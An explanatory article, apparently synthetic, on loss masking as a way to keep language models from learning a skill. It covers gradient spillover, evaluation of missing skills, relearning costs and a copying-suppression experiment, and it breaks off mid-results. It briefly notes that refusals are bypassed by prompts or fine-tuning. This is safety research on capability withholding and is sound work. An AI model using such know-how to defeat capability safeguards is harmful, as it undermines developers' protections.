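# Loss masking as a way to keep a language model from learning a skill, and its limits

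## What loss masking is and what it would have to achieve

Loss masking means training a language model without scoring its predictions of certain words in the training text, though the model still reads those words. Developers have long used it for purposes such as training a chatbot to write answers rather than questions. Since 2025, several research groups have tried a more ambitious use, which is to keep a model from learning a skill or subject that its training text contains. Whether that works depends on what the model still learns from reading the masked words, and on what it means for a model to lack a skill, which people define in quite different ways.

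### How a language model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Training consists of running the model over a great deal of text and comparing those probabilities with what actually came next. The comparison yields a number, the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives about 0.69, and a probability of one in a thousand gives about 6.9. Over a text of $T$ tokens the developer takes the average:

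$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. For each weight, the gradient gives how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The training program changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of text.

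A language model uses the same weights at every position, whether it is predicting the next token after "The sailor had" or in the middle of a Python program. An update from one position therefore changes its predictions at all the others, so leaving a prediction out of the loss doesn't guarantee that the model never gets better at it.

### The masked loss

In loss masking the developer picks out a set $U$ of positions that count and averages over those alone:

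$$L_{\text{masked}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation. An equivalent notation gives each position a mask value of 1 if it counts toward the loss and 0 if it is masked. The context $x_{<t}$ still includes every earlier token, masked or not.

In this example, the developer wants the model to learn no medicine, and the sentence is "The sailor had scurvy and rested". The probabilities below are invented.

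| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1 |
| sailor | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1 |
| had | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1 |
| scurvy | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0 |
| and | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1 |
| rested | 0.02 | 3.91 | 1 |

The ordinary loss is the average of all six values, about 3.45. The masked loss is the average of the five unmasked values, about 2.76. With the mask on, no term in the loss rewards the model for giving "scurvy" a higher probability after "The sailor had".

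The model makes the skipped prediction at "had", one word before "scurvy". At "scurvy" itself, it predicts "and", and that prediction counts in full toward the loss, as does the prediction of "rested" one step later. The gradients from both flow back through whatever the model computed at "scurvy".

Loss masking requires a way to choose which tokens have their loss set to zero. Şahin and colleagues, who target the copying of repeated text, use a mechanical rule about pairs of tokens that have occurred before. For a subject like medicine, researchers usually train a classifier to label the text, and classifiers make mistakes. The skill or subject that a developer wants absent is usually called the forget domain, and everything the developer wants to keep is the retain domain.

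### Techniques that resemble it

"Masking" has several other meanings in machine learning. The best known comes from BERT, a model that learns by filling in blanks. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "the early bird catches the worm", where "early" and "worm" are hidden and the model is trained to restore them from the words on both sides. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says 15% of tokens are selected for prediction. BERT's masked tokens are hidden from the model and are the only ones that count towards the loss, whereas in loss masking the model can see the masked tokens but they don't count towards the loss.

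Attention masking controls which tokens a model can use while it processes another token. Every left-to-right model uses it to hide later tokens. Loss masking doesn't change the attention mask, so later tokens can still attend to the ones masked from the loss. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) stress this about their own version in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*.

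Like loss masking, token removal skips the prediction of each unwanted token, but it also replaces the token with a placeholder so the model never sees it. Rathi and Radford tried both methods on medical text (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). Document filtering is less precise because it removes whole documents. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues used a classifier to find and remove harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025).

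Unlearning tries to remove something from a finished model by further training or editing. A common example is RMU, which pushes the model's internal states on forget-domain text towards a random vector. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) use a method with a similar name to loss masking, "selective gradient masking". They keep the loss on forget-domain text but let that text update only a designated part of the network, which they later delete.

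### Where the technique came from

Loss masking became routine in instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each example pairs a prompt with a response, and the developer wants the model to write the response. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), on two Arabic-centred models, describes masking the loss on the prompt "similarly to Alpaca", an earlier instruction-tuned model, so that short responses aren't put at a disadvantage. Masking the prompt is still standard advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

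Masking the prompt in instruction tuning was not meant to keep the model ignorant of anything, and it may not even give the best performance. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on three datasets while varying the weight on prompt and response tokens. Ignoring the prompt and counting the response in full did not give the best average score in any of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset. Putting some weight on the prompt often helped, so the mask seems to withhold something a model can use.

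A separate line of work used loss masking against memorisation. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the goldfish loss, which skips scattered tokens to keep the model from reciting a passage verbatim. *Apertus* (2025) describes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with it. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) wrote in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization* that others had alluded to using loss masking for personal data without testing it thoroughly.

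*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a more recent use of loss masking, in which an invented marker token is inserted throughout a training corpus and only the predictions of that marker are masked. The model learns to let the marker influence the text that follows, but doesn't learn to write the marker itself. Under an ordinary system prompt, the resulting model behaved much more safely than an otherwise identical model trained without the mask, though the mechanism is still poorly understood.

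Loss masking is meant to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous capability, so that there is nothing to elicit later. A developer could instead train on everything and then teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but clever prompts get around refusals and a little fine-tuning removes them. Rathi and Radford argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* argues, in the context of document filtering, that a model that doesn't know how to build a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. Loss masking would ideally produce the same ignorance while keeping each document whole, so that its sentences still make sense and the model can learn from the harmless words around the masked ones.

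But Wang and colleagues chose loss masking for nearly the opposite reason. They wanted a model that could recognise toxic language without writing it, and they expected it to learn what the masked words mean from the unmasked ones. Rathi and Radford list the same effect as a possible drawback, since a model that sees medical words in context may form useful internal representations of them. Both papers use the same operation, and it can't reliably achieve both aims. If masking reliably let a model understand text without being able to generate it, it would be a poor way to keep the model from learning the subject.

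### Three claims about a missing skill

A developer who masks every medical token and says the model can't do medicine might mean that it doesn't produce medical text, that it has no medical competence, or that nobody could easily teach it medicine. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs its own test.

*Not produced* is a claim about behaviour, which one can test by prompting the model and reading its output, or by measuring its loss on medical text. These tests unfairly favour loss masking, because the model has had no direct training to emit the masked words and may give them low probabilities whatever it has learned about them. Rathi and Radford therefore describe raw loss as somewhat "privileged" by the technique. Shilov and colleagues had a similar problem when they removed Spanish from a small bilingual model. A network can have a very high loss on Spanish merely because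 it gives every Spanish token a low probability, so they fitted a correction to the output scores before measuring the loss.

*Not possessed* describes what the model is able to do, so a test has to make sure that an unfamiliar task format doesn't hide the skill. This usually means training the model briefly on the format before asking forget-domain questions. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models on about 122,000 general multiple-choice questions before testing them on medical exams. Accuracy on held-out questions of the same general kind rose from 23% to 66%. Without that training, a low medical score could have meant only that the model couldn't answer multiple-choice questions. This format also helps in studying loss masking because the model answers with a letter, so it can show medical knowledge without producing medical words. Another method is to train a simple classifier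 on the model's internal states, as Wang and colleagues did to test whether their models could distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones.

Task training can teach a skill as well as reveal it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes between making an already reachable behaviour more reliable and extending what the model can reach, and warns that a better score after fine-tuning doesn't settle which has happened. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions of the same distinction. In an experiment on masking, the practical safeguard is to keep forget-domain content out of the task training, so that whatever the model then gets right must come from what it had already learned.

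How hard a skill is to regain matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further. The measure is how much further training on forget-domain text it takes to bring the treated model up to the level of an untreated one. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) fine-tunes on medical articles from PubMed and counts the tokens until the treated model matches an unfiltered model's loss on held-out articles. For each model, it uses the learning rate and schedule that reach that loss soonest, because poorly chosen settings would make any safeguard look stronger than it is.

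The absolute numbers are useful for comparing methods within one experiment, but not for comparing different experiments. Glarou and Jaggi's model of about a billion parameters, trained without the most medical documents, caught up after 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues' 254-million-parameter model, trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles, needed 85 million. The models, corpora and fine-tuning set-ups all differ, so this 850-fold gap doesn't show how much harder biology is to teach than medicine.

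Even within one experiment, the computation a filtered model needs to catch up depends on which ability is measured. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences, leaving out proteins from viruses. Their 3-billion-parameter model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) to recover its ability to predict viral sequences, but only 4.8 to 7.1 to recover its ability to predict the effects of mutations. Filtering did damage the model's performance on viral proteins, but even the larger recovery cost at most about 80 dollars in computing time.

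### Compute slowdown

Another measure expresses the effect of a treatment in terms of wasted training. Say a developer spends 1,000 units of compute on a model with medical tokens masked, and it ends with a loss of 3.0 on medical text. She also trains several untreated models of different sizes and plots their medical loss against the compute each one took. The curve passes 3.0 at 10 units. The compute slowdown is 1,000 divided by 10, or 100: an untreated model gets equally far in medicine on a hundredth of the budget. Rathi and Radford calculate it like this, reading the untreated model's compute off a curve with both axes logarithmic. (Their appendix writes the fraction the other way up, but the slowdowns they quote are of this kind.)

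Slowdown expresses a difference in loss in terms of compute, which is useful because a difference of, say, 0.4 means little by itself. But it is still based on loss, so it gives masking the same unfair advantage that loss does. It also doesn't predict how hard the skill is to relearn. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token removal gave a slowdown more than 200 times that of document filtering, but made relearning only about nine times as hard.

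### Strings, subjects and skills

The kind of thing the developer wants to withhold also matters. A memorised string is a fixed run of tokens, such as a phone number or a page of a novel. To recite it, the model must get every token right in turn, so masking a few tokens may be enough to prevent recitation. How hard the string is to relearn hardly matters, because anyone who could train the model on it already has it.

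A body of knowledge can be worded in many ways. The fact that lemons cure scurvy can appear in a medical textbook, a naval history or a children's story, and a reader might infer it from sentences that contain no medical terms. A mask has to cover every statement of the fact, and even then the model may infer it from the remaining text. Retraining is also a more serious threat for a body of knowledge than for a string, since an attacker may have some of the medical literature, train the model on it and hope that it generalises to the rest.

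A general skill is even harder to tie to particular tokens. Şahin and colleagues target copying, which a model can learn from nearly any text because nearly all text repeats itself. The skill works even on random sequences that appear in no training document. Their masking rule covers close to a third of all training tokens. A developer who wanted to keep a model from learning deception or long-range planning would have no such rule, and would have to decide which tokens in a novel teach the skill.

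## How a model learns about positions it is never trained to predict

A model can get better at predicting masked words because all positions share the same weights and because gradients from the loss on later words flow back through the masked positions. Masking can also make the model's predictions understate what it has learned, because a word that never counts as the right answer loses probability everywhere.

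### Shared weights

A language model first computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose the training program takes one step on an unmasked position $x_u$, where the right answer is $y_u$. That step also changes the prediction at some masked position $x_m$. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break the change into three factors:

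$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_m) \approx -\eta\, A(x_m)\, K(x_m, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities and $\eta$ for the learning rate. The factors are easiest to read from right to left.

- $G = \pi(x_u) - e_{y_u}$ is the model's error at the unmasked position, where $e_{y_u}$ has a 1 for the right token and a 0 for every other. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, the entry for that token is −0.8. The entry for each wrong token is simply its probability.
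- $K = \nabla_\theta z(x_m)\,\nabla_\theta z(x_u)^\top$ measures how similarly the network treats the two positions, with $z$ standing for the logits. It is large if the two sets of logits depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero if they depend on different weights. Its usual name is the empirical neural tangent kernel.
- $A = I - \mathbf{1}\pi(x_m)^\top$ turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average change, because the probabilities have to keep adding up to 1.

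The approximation leaves out terms of order $\eta^2$, so it holds for small steps. In his thesis, Ren (2025), *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends it to whole texts, where the contributions of all scored positions add up. With a loss mask, the only scored positions are those in the unmasked set $U$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_m) \approx -\eta \sum_{u \in U} A(x_m)\, K(x_m, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

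Masking position $m$ removes the term where $u = m$. That term is usually the largest single one, but a pretraining corpus contributes billions of others.

A model with only two weights shows how much training on an unmasked example can change the prediction for a masked one. It multiplies each weight by a feature of the input, adds the results, and passes the sum $s$ through the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ to get the probability that the answer is 1. Both weights start at 0, so every probability starts at 0.50. The unmasked example has features (1, 0), the masked example has features (0.8, 0.6), and the correct answer to both is 1.

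The error on the unmasked example is 0.50 − 1 = −0.50, so one step of size 1 moves the weights to (0.5, 0). On the masked example the sum is now 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which gives a probability of about 0.60. The model has improved on an example that contributed nothing to the loss. After 21 such steps the weights are about (3, 0), and the probability is about 0.92 on the masked example and 0.95 on the unmasked one.

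The similarity term in this model is just the product of the two feature lists, 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Other masked features give other results:

| Masked features | Similarity to (1, 0) | Probability after one step | Probability at weights (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

If the masked example has features (0, 1), the mask works perfectly, because that example depends only on a weight that training on the unmasked example never changes. If it has features (−0.8, 0.6), training on the unmasked example makes the model worse at the masked one. Ren's thesis describes earlier work that similarly sorted pairs of real training examples into interchangeable, orthogonal and contradictory ones.

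Medical and non-medical text can't be entirely orthogonal, though a developer who masks medical text would like them to be. A medical article has the same grammar as any other article, and much of its biology and chemistry also appears in text that the developer wants to keep.

In the thesis's example with handwritten digits, a single training step on an image of a 4 also makes the network give a higher probability of "4" to an image of a 9, while its prediction for a 0 hardly changes. For language models, Ren and Sutherland use the same analysis to suggest why fine-tuning can strengthen some hallucinations. A model trained on the answer to question B may use phrases or facts from it to answer question A. In the thesis's experiments, models of about 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters were each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the decomposition to a different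 kind of spillover, in which models that learn to refuse harmful requests then refuse harmless ones too. It follows only the first token of the reply, to keep the calculation manageable.

How similarly a network treats two positions can change during training. Ren assumes only that the ranking of similarities stays fairly stable, and in the digit experiment it did so after about 30 unstable passes through the data. But *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports a case in which one example's effect on learning another reverses. Extra weight on "dog" helps a network learn "sparrow" while it is learning to tell animals from plants, but hinders it once it starts telling mammals from birds. Retraining supported this reading, since leaving examples out when their influence peaked changed the loss more than leaving them out at other times.

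A constant similarity term is a better approximation for fine-tuning, which *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats as nearly linear. A mask meant to prevent a skill from forming has to work throughout pretraining, when the network changes much more. Measuring similarity in the finished model therefore wouldn't reliably estimate how much the model had learned about its masked positions during pretraining.

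Such measurements may still help in choosing a mask. The thesis reports a project on reinforcement learning in which penalising a wrong solution also penalised the correct steps inside it. The researchers scored each token by whether penalising it did more harm than good, masked the tokens where it did more harm, and got more stable training and better reasoning. Someone trying to withhold a skill could do roughly the reverse, and also mask the positions where training most improves predictions on forget-domain text. The model would then learn less of the retain domain, because training on those positions also teaches it things the developer wants to keep.

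### Gradients through attention

In the sentence "The sailor had scurvy, so the captain bought lemons", a classifier might flag only "scurvy" as medical, so that only the loss on that word is masked. To predict "lemons", the model can attend to "scurvy" and use its hidden state, the list of numbers that the network has computed for that token. The gradient from "lemons" changes both the weights that use the hidden state and the weights that produced it. If lemons follow scurvy often enough in the corpus, the network learns to compute something about citrus fruit whenever it processes "scurvy". It has then learned a medical fact without being trained to predict a medical word.

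Wang, Finlayson and colleagues point out that the hidden state of a masked word is trained only through attention, which their method relies on. This is true for every word in a run of masked words except the last. The hidden state there is also trained directly, because the model uses it to predict the next word, which counts toward the loss.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the direct signal from the one that arrives through attention. They imagine that each position has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$, although in reality all the copies are the same. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the full gradient is

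$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ train a position for its own prediction, and the terms with $j > i$ train it to be useful for later predictions. Masking the prediction at position $i$ sets $\ell_i$ to zero but leaves every term in which a later, unmasked position trains position $i$.

Those later terms alone can train a model to perform a computation. Wu and colleagues built an artificial task in which each position receives a random number, $x$. Usually the model just repeats the number. Occasionally it must add up $\sin(10x)$ for the ten previous numbers, which is hard for a two-layer network to do all at once but easy if each position has already computed its own sine. No position needs its own sine for its own answer, but the ordinary model still learned to compute it in advance, and a linear readout could recover it from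 the hidden state.

They then trained "myopic" models, in which no gradient passes from a later position's loss to an earlier hidden state. When the sum appeared at 30% of positions, the ordinary model had a normalised error of 0.003 and the myopic model 1.03, while always answering zero gives 1.26. Even when the sum appeared at only 1% of positions, the ordinary model's error was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model. So a model can learn to do a computation at one position solely because it lowers the loss at later positions, which is the situation at a masked position.

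The gap between normal and myopic training, which blocks gradients from later positions, was much smaller on ordinary English. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token reached 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the loss reduction that came from context. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models mostly compute what helps with the next token, and that the same features happen to be useful at later positions.

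In this experiment, the gradients that masking leaves seem to add little, but they were removed while each position kept its direct signal. Loss masking does the reverse, removing the direct signal and keeping the later ones. If the features that help with the next word are largely the ones that help with later words, training a position only for later words could build much of what it needs for its own masked prediction. The experiment doesn't show how much. The gap also grew with model size in tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Those tests used sequences of only 64 tokens, and a long document gives each masked word many more later words to help predict.

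A developer could block part of this route by applying the myopic cut only at masked positions. The model could still use masked words to predict later ones, but gradients from the loss on those predictions would no longer pass through the hidden states at masked positions. Training on unmasked text would still improve the weights that produce those states.

Some models have a more direct connection between reading a word and predicting it. With tied embeddings, which Shilov and colleagues used in all their models, the same list of numbers represents a token when the model reads it and when the model scores it as a possible next token. An update that helps the model read "scurvy" therefore also changes the logit for "scurvy", though it doesn't necessarily raise it.

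### Words that are never the right answer

In the decomposition above, the error term $G$ has a positive entry for every wrong token, equal to that token's probability. Gradient descent moves against the error, so each training step lowers the logits of all the wrong tokens. Ordinarily, a token's logit also rises whenever that token is the right answer, which offsets these decreases. If the developer always masks the token when it is the right answer, the decreases are never offset.

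Every unmasked position in the corpus pushes the word's probability down, but each push is tiny because an untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives each token a probability of about 0.00002. The pushes get weaker as the word's probability falls, so the decline slows down but never reverses by itself. The simplest way for the network to lower the probability is to learn a low output bias, which is a fixed deduction from the word's logit in every context, regardless of whether the network understands the word.

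An invented example shows how a low bias can hide what a model has learned. Suppose two models each have three options: "scurvy", "asthma" and everything else, which has a logit of 0. The first model has learned some medicine. It gives "scurvy" a logit of −8 and "asthma" −11 after a sentence about a sailor with bleeding gums, and the reverse after a sentence about a wheezing child. The second has learned no medicine and gives both words −8 after both sentences. Both models have a loss of 8.00 on the correct word, to two decimal places.

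Adding 8 to the logits of both medical words in every context lowers the informed model's loss to 0.72 and the ignorant model's to 1.10. The correction contains no information about which illness goes with which symptom, so the informed model's lower loss must come from associations it had already learned. Before the correction, that model would almost never have written "scurvy" when generating text freely, but it could have done well on a multiple-choice test.

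Shilov and colleagues make a correction of this kind before they report losses. After training, they add one adjustable number to the logit of each of the 50,257 tokens and fit these numbers to minimise

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{forget}} + 100\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

The fit leaves the network unchanged. With the factor of 100, the fit can recover performance on the forget domain only where this barely harms the retain domain. Without it, the fit could lower the forget loss by making Spanish or biological words more likely everywhere. The fit uses text from both domains, even for models whose training data contained no forget-domain text. This slightly favours the forgotten skill, because the fitted numbers can reflect how common each word is in forget-domain text. The comparison between methods is still fair because every model gets the same help.

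Shilov and colleagues devised the calibration for models that had lost parameters or had never seen the forget domain, but it is at least as justified for loss masking, which systematically creates low biases. The distortion would vary from word to word. A good classifier would mask "metformin", a diabetes drug, almost every time, but "cold" would still be a target in weather reports. A high average loss on medical text could therefore come largely from specialised vocabulary, while the model predicts more common words quite well.

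In a masked medical article, the model is trained to predict only the non-medical words, so it could learn to favour them specifically when the surrounding text is medical. Calibration that adds a fixed number to each token's logit can't undo this, because the number is the same in every context. Even after calibration, then, a high loss on medical words is weak evidence that the model lacks medical knowledge.

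An alternative to masking is to penalise the unwanted words, as Wang, Finlayson and colleagues do in a variant of their method. Ren and Sutherland found that in preference training, strongly penalising an answer that is already unlikely can also lower the probability of other answers, including the desired ones. They call this the squeezing effect. Masking avoids it at the masked position, because the loss there neither rewards nor penalises any word.

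### Training on only some of the tokens

Developers routinely leave many tokens out of the loss for reasons unrelated to safety, and their models don't seem to lose the corresponding skills.

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training existing models on mathematical web pages but computed the loss on only 60 to 70% of the tokens. The models still read every page in full. To choose the tokens, they first trained a reference model on high-quality mathematical text. They then subtracted the reference model's loss on each token from the current model's loss and kept the tokens with the largest differences. These are tokens that the current model gets wrong but a better-trained model can predict. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 38.1% on nine mathematical tests, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. A 7-billion-parameter model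 averaged 66.2%, compared with 55.8% after ordinary training.

Much of the gain came from training the reference model on curated text. When Lin and colleagues trained it on the same web pages instead, the small model's average on six tests rose only from 21.5% to 24.8%. That was still an improvement, even though the loss left out 40% of the tokens.

This result is weak evidence about withholding a skill, because Lin and colleagues kept the tokens that taught the most mathematics, which a safety mask would drop. They dropped tokens that were noisy or already familiar. In an ordinary training run on the same pages, they had found that 51% of tokens had a low loss from beginning to end, and only 26% showed a marked fall in loss. Their program also ranked the tokens of each batch afresh, so its selection could change during training, whereas a safety mask would drop the informative tokens every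 time.

Training on the selected tokens didn't improve predictions of all the unselected ones, either. Lin and colleagues found that as mathematical ability improved, the loss on selected tokens fell, but a lower loss on unselected tokens went with worse performance. This fits the decomposition, in which spillover can help or harm.

Reinforcement learning offers a more extreme case. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, trained models to solve mathematical problems by rewarding correct final answers. They applied the training signal only to the 20% of tokens in each batch at which the model had been least certain what to write. Their measure of uncertainty was entropy,

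$$H_t = -\sum_{j} p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

which is zero when the model gives all the probability to one token and rises as it spreads the probability over more. The most uncertain tokens tended to be words like "however", "suppose" and "since", where a solution can go in several directions. The most certain ones completed a word or an expression.

Without the signal from the other 80% of tokens, the mean score on six mathematical benchmarks rose from 66.6% to 70.7% for a model with 32 billion parameters, from 61.4% to 64.4% for one with 14 billion, and from 53.7% to 54.2% for one with 8 billion. Training on only those 80%, where the model was more certain, gave much worse results.

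The error term helps to explain this. If the model writes a token it gave a probability of 0.999, there is almost no error to correct, so masking that token removes almost no gradient. More than half of the tokens in the sample had an entropy below 0.01. The mask covered four-fifths of the positions but removed a much smaller share of the training signal. The model could also already complete its words and expressions. At the end of training, about 87% of the most uncertain positions were still those where the original model had been most uncertain, a pattern Wang, Yu and colleagues attribute to pretraining.

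Wang, Yu and colleagues also tried a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, which got only about 1% of the training problems right and often repeated itself. They therefore fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions written by a stronger model before applying reinforcement learning to the selected tokens. The selective version again did better, but both versions did poorly, and the researchers themselves find this result less convincing.

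Chat models are a closer example of a skill that training never directly rewards. Fine-tuning usually masks the user's side of the conversation, but the finished models can still write it. *Magpie* (2024) uses this ability to produce training data. It gives a chat model such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a plausible question. The model then answers the question, and the pair becomes a training example. Llama-3 models trained on such data could beat a version of GPT-4 Turbo on a test of how well models follow instructions.

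If fine-tuning always masked the user's turn, it never directly trained the model to begin a question straight after that marker. The model could still have learned what belongs there from later parts of the conversation, which depend on the question and were not masked. It could also have learned to write questions in pretraining, because the web is full of forums, interviews and lists of frequently asked questions. Some developers may also train on whole conversations before they start masking, so we can't tell from the success of this prompt how the model learned to write questions.

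In all three practices, the models had gone through ordinary pretraining, with every token counting towards the loss, before the mask was applied. If a model already had the masked skill, later training didn't have to teach it through shared weights or attention. The results show that leaving tokens out of the loss doesn't erase an existing ability, but they don't show whether it can prevent a model from learning one. A fair test has to apply the mask from the first step of pretraining. Because any mask reduces the amount of training, the test also needs a comparison model with the same number of positions masked at random, like the one Şahin and colleagues trained to study copying.

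## Masking the positions that teach copying

Şahin and colleagues used a mask of this kind from the first step of pretraining to target copying, which means continuing a repeated sequence by looking up how it continued earlier in the same text. They excluded from the loss every position where copying could have predicted the token. They call the method HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

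Copying suits such a test better than medicine would, because masking it requires no classifier and researchers know which parts of a network do the copying. Random tokens can also test copying in isolation, because knowledge of language doesn't help a model predict them.

### Induction heads

The layers of a language model contain *attention heads*. At each position, a head gives a weight to every position so far and collects information from each in proportion to its weight. Copying takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a story begins "Captain Varga left early" and later reaches the word "Captain" again.

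1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* passes information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Varga" then carries a record that "Captain" came just before.
2. In a later layer, an *induction head* compares the current token, "Captain", with these records. It gives most of its weight to the position of "Varga", where the record matches, and raises the logit of "Varga".

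Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which they call prefix matching, and it must raise that token's logit. They had earlier found such heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models, which makes sense if an induction head needs the output of an earlier head. The circuit doesn't depend on which token follows which, so it can copy even random sequences.

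To score a head on prefix matching, Şahin and colleagues feed the model $s = 25$ random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again, and compute

$$\text{PrefixMatching}(h) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A^{(h)}_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

Here $A^{(h)}_{j,k}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $k$ when it is at position $j$. Position $s+i$ holds the second occurrence of the $i$-th token, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed the first occurrence. A head that always put all its weight on position $i+1$ when at position $s+i$ would score 100%.

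In ordinary training, induction heads appear suddenly and early, together with a bump in the loss curve. Around the same time, the model gets much better at using a long context. Olsson and colleagues suggested, on evidence they called preliminary and indirect, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern or a task from the text in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues built HAPAX to test this idea. If the idea were right, a model that couldn't copy should also be bad at learning other things from context.

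### The masking rule

Şahin and colleagues first tried penalising or resetting the heads themselves, and the models learned to copy anyway. So they removed the incentive instead. Their rule masks a position if its token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context window, which is 2,048 tokens long. The positions that count are

$$U = \{\, t : \text{no } i < t \text{ has } (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{t-1}, x_t) \,\}$$

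Take the sentence "the dog chased the cat and the dog barked", with each word as one token.

| Token | Has this pair occurred before? | What copying would predict | Counts toward the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | – | nothing | yes |
| dog | no | nothing | yes |
| chased | no | nothing | yes |
| the | no | nothing | yes |
| cat | no | "dog" | yes |
| and | no | nothing | yes |
| the | no | nothing | yes |
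| dog | yes, "the dog" | "dog" or "cat" | no |
| barked | no | "chased" | yes |

Only the second "dog" is masked. The third "the" stays in the loss because the word before it, "and", had not occurred earlier, so an induction head had nothing to match. For the same reason, the first token of any repeated phrase stays in the loss.

An induction head would have promoted a wrong word at "cat" and "barked", and both positions count toward the loss. At any unmasked position, the pair formed by the previous token and the correct one is new, so whatever followed the previous token earlier in the text can't be correct. HAPAX therefore removes every reward for copying but still penalizes it when it gives the wrong answer. A mask on medical words has a milder version of this effect, since words that are never the right answer slowly lose probability everywhere. In HAPAX, the word that can't be right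 changes from one position to the next, but a network that can identify it can also learn to lower its probability.

The rule matches only identical tokens. "National" and " National" with a space in front are separate tokens, but the network represents them in much the same way, so a near-repeat could still teach some copying. Şahin and colleagues trained a stricter variant, Thresholded-HAPAX, that also masks near-repeats. It compares the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them) by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Two tokens match if their similarity is above 0.3, a threshold that on average matches each token with its four nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.

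The researchers deliberately set the threshold low to make sure they caught the copying signal, accepting that this would also mask useful text. They also considered comparing spellings, but a rule that matched tokens up to three edits apart would have matched many more pairs, over a quarter of them with dissimilar embeddings. The embeddings came from the ordinary model after it was fully trained, so the stricter mask required first training a model that could copy. That would be awkward for a dangerous skill, though a small model might be enough.

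### How much copying remained

The main models all have about a billion parameters and use the same architecture and settings as Pythia, a family of openly published research models. They trained for 19,900 steps on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public mixture of web pages, books, code and papers. HAPAX masked 13.2 billion of those tokens (31.7%), and the stricter variant masked 52.5%.

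The exam consists of 1,000 repeated random sequences like the one used for scoring heads, and the model must supply the last token. After 5,000 steps the results were:

| Training | Accuracy on repeated random tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% |
| Equally many positions masked at random | 93.5% |
| HAPAX | 13.3% |

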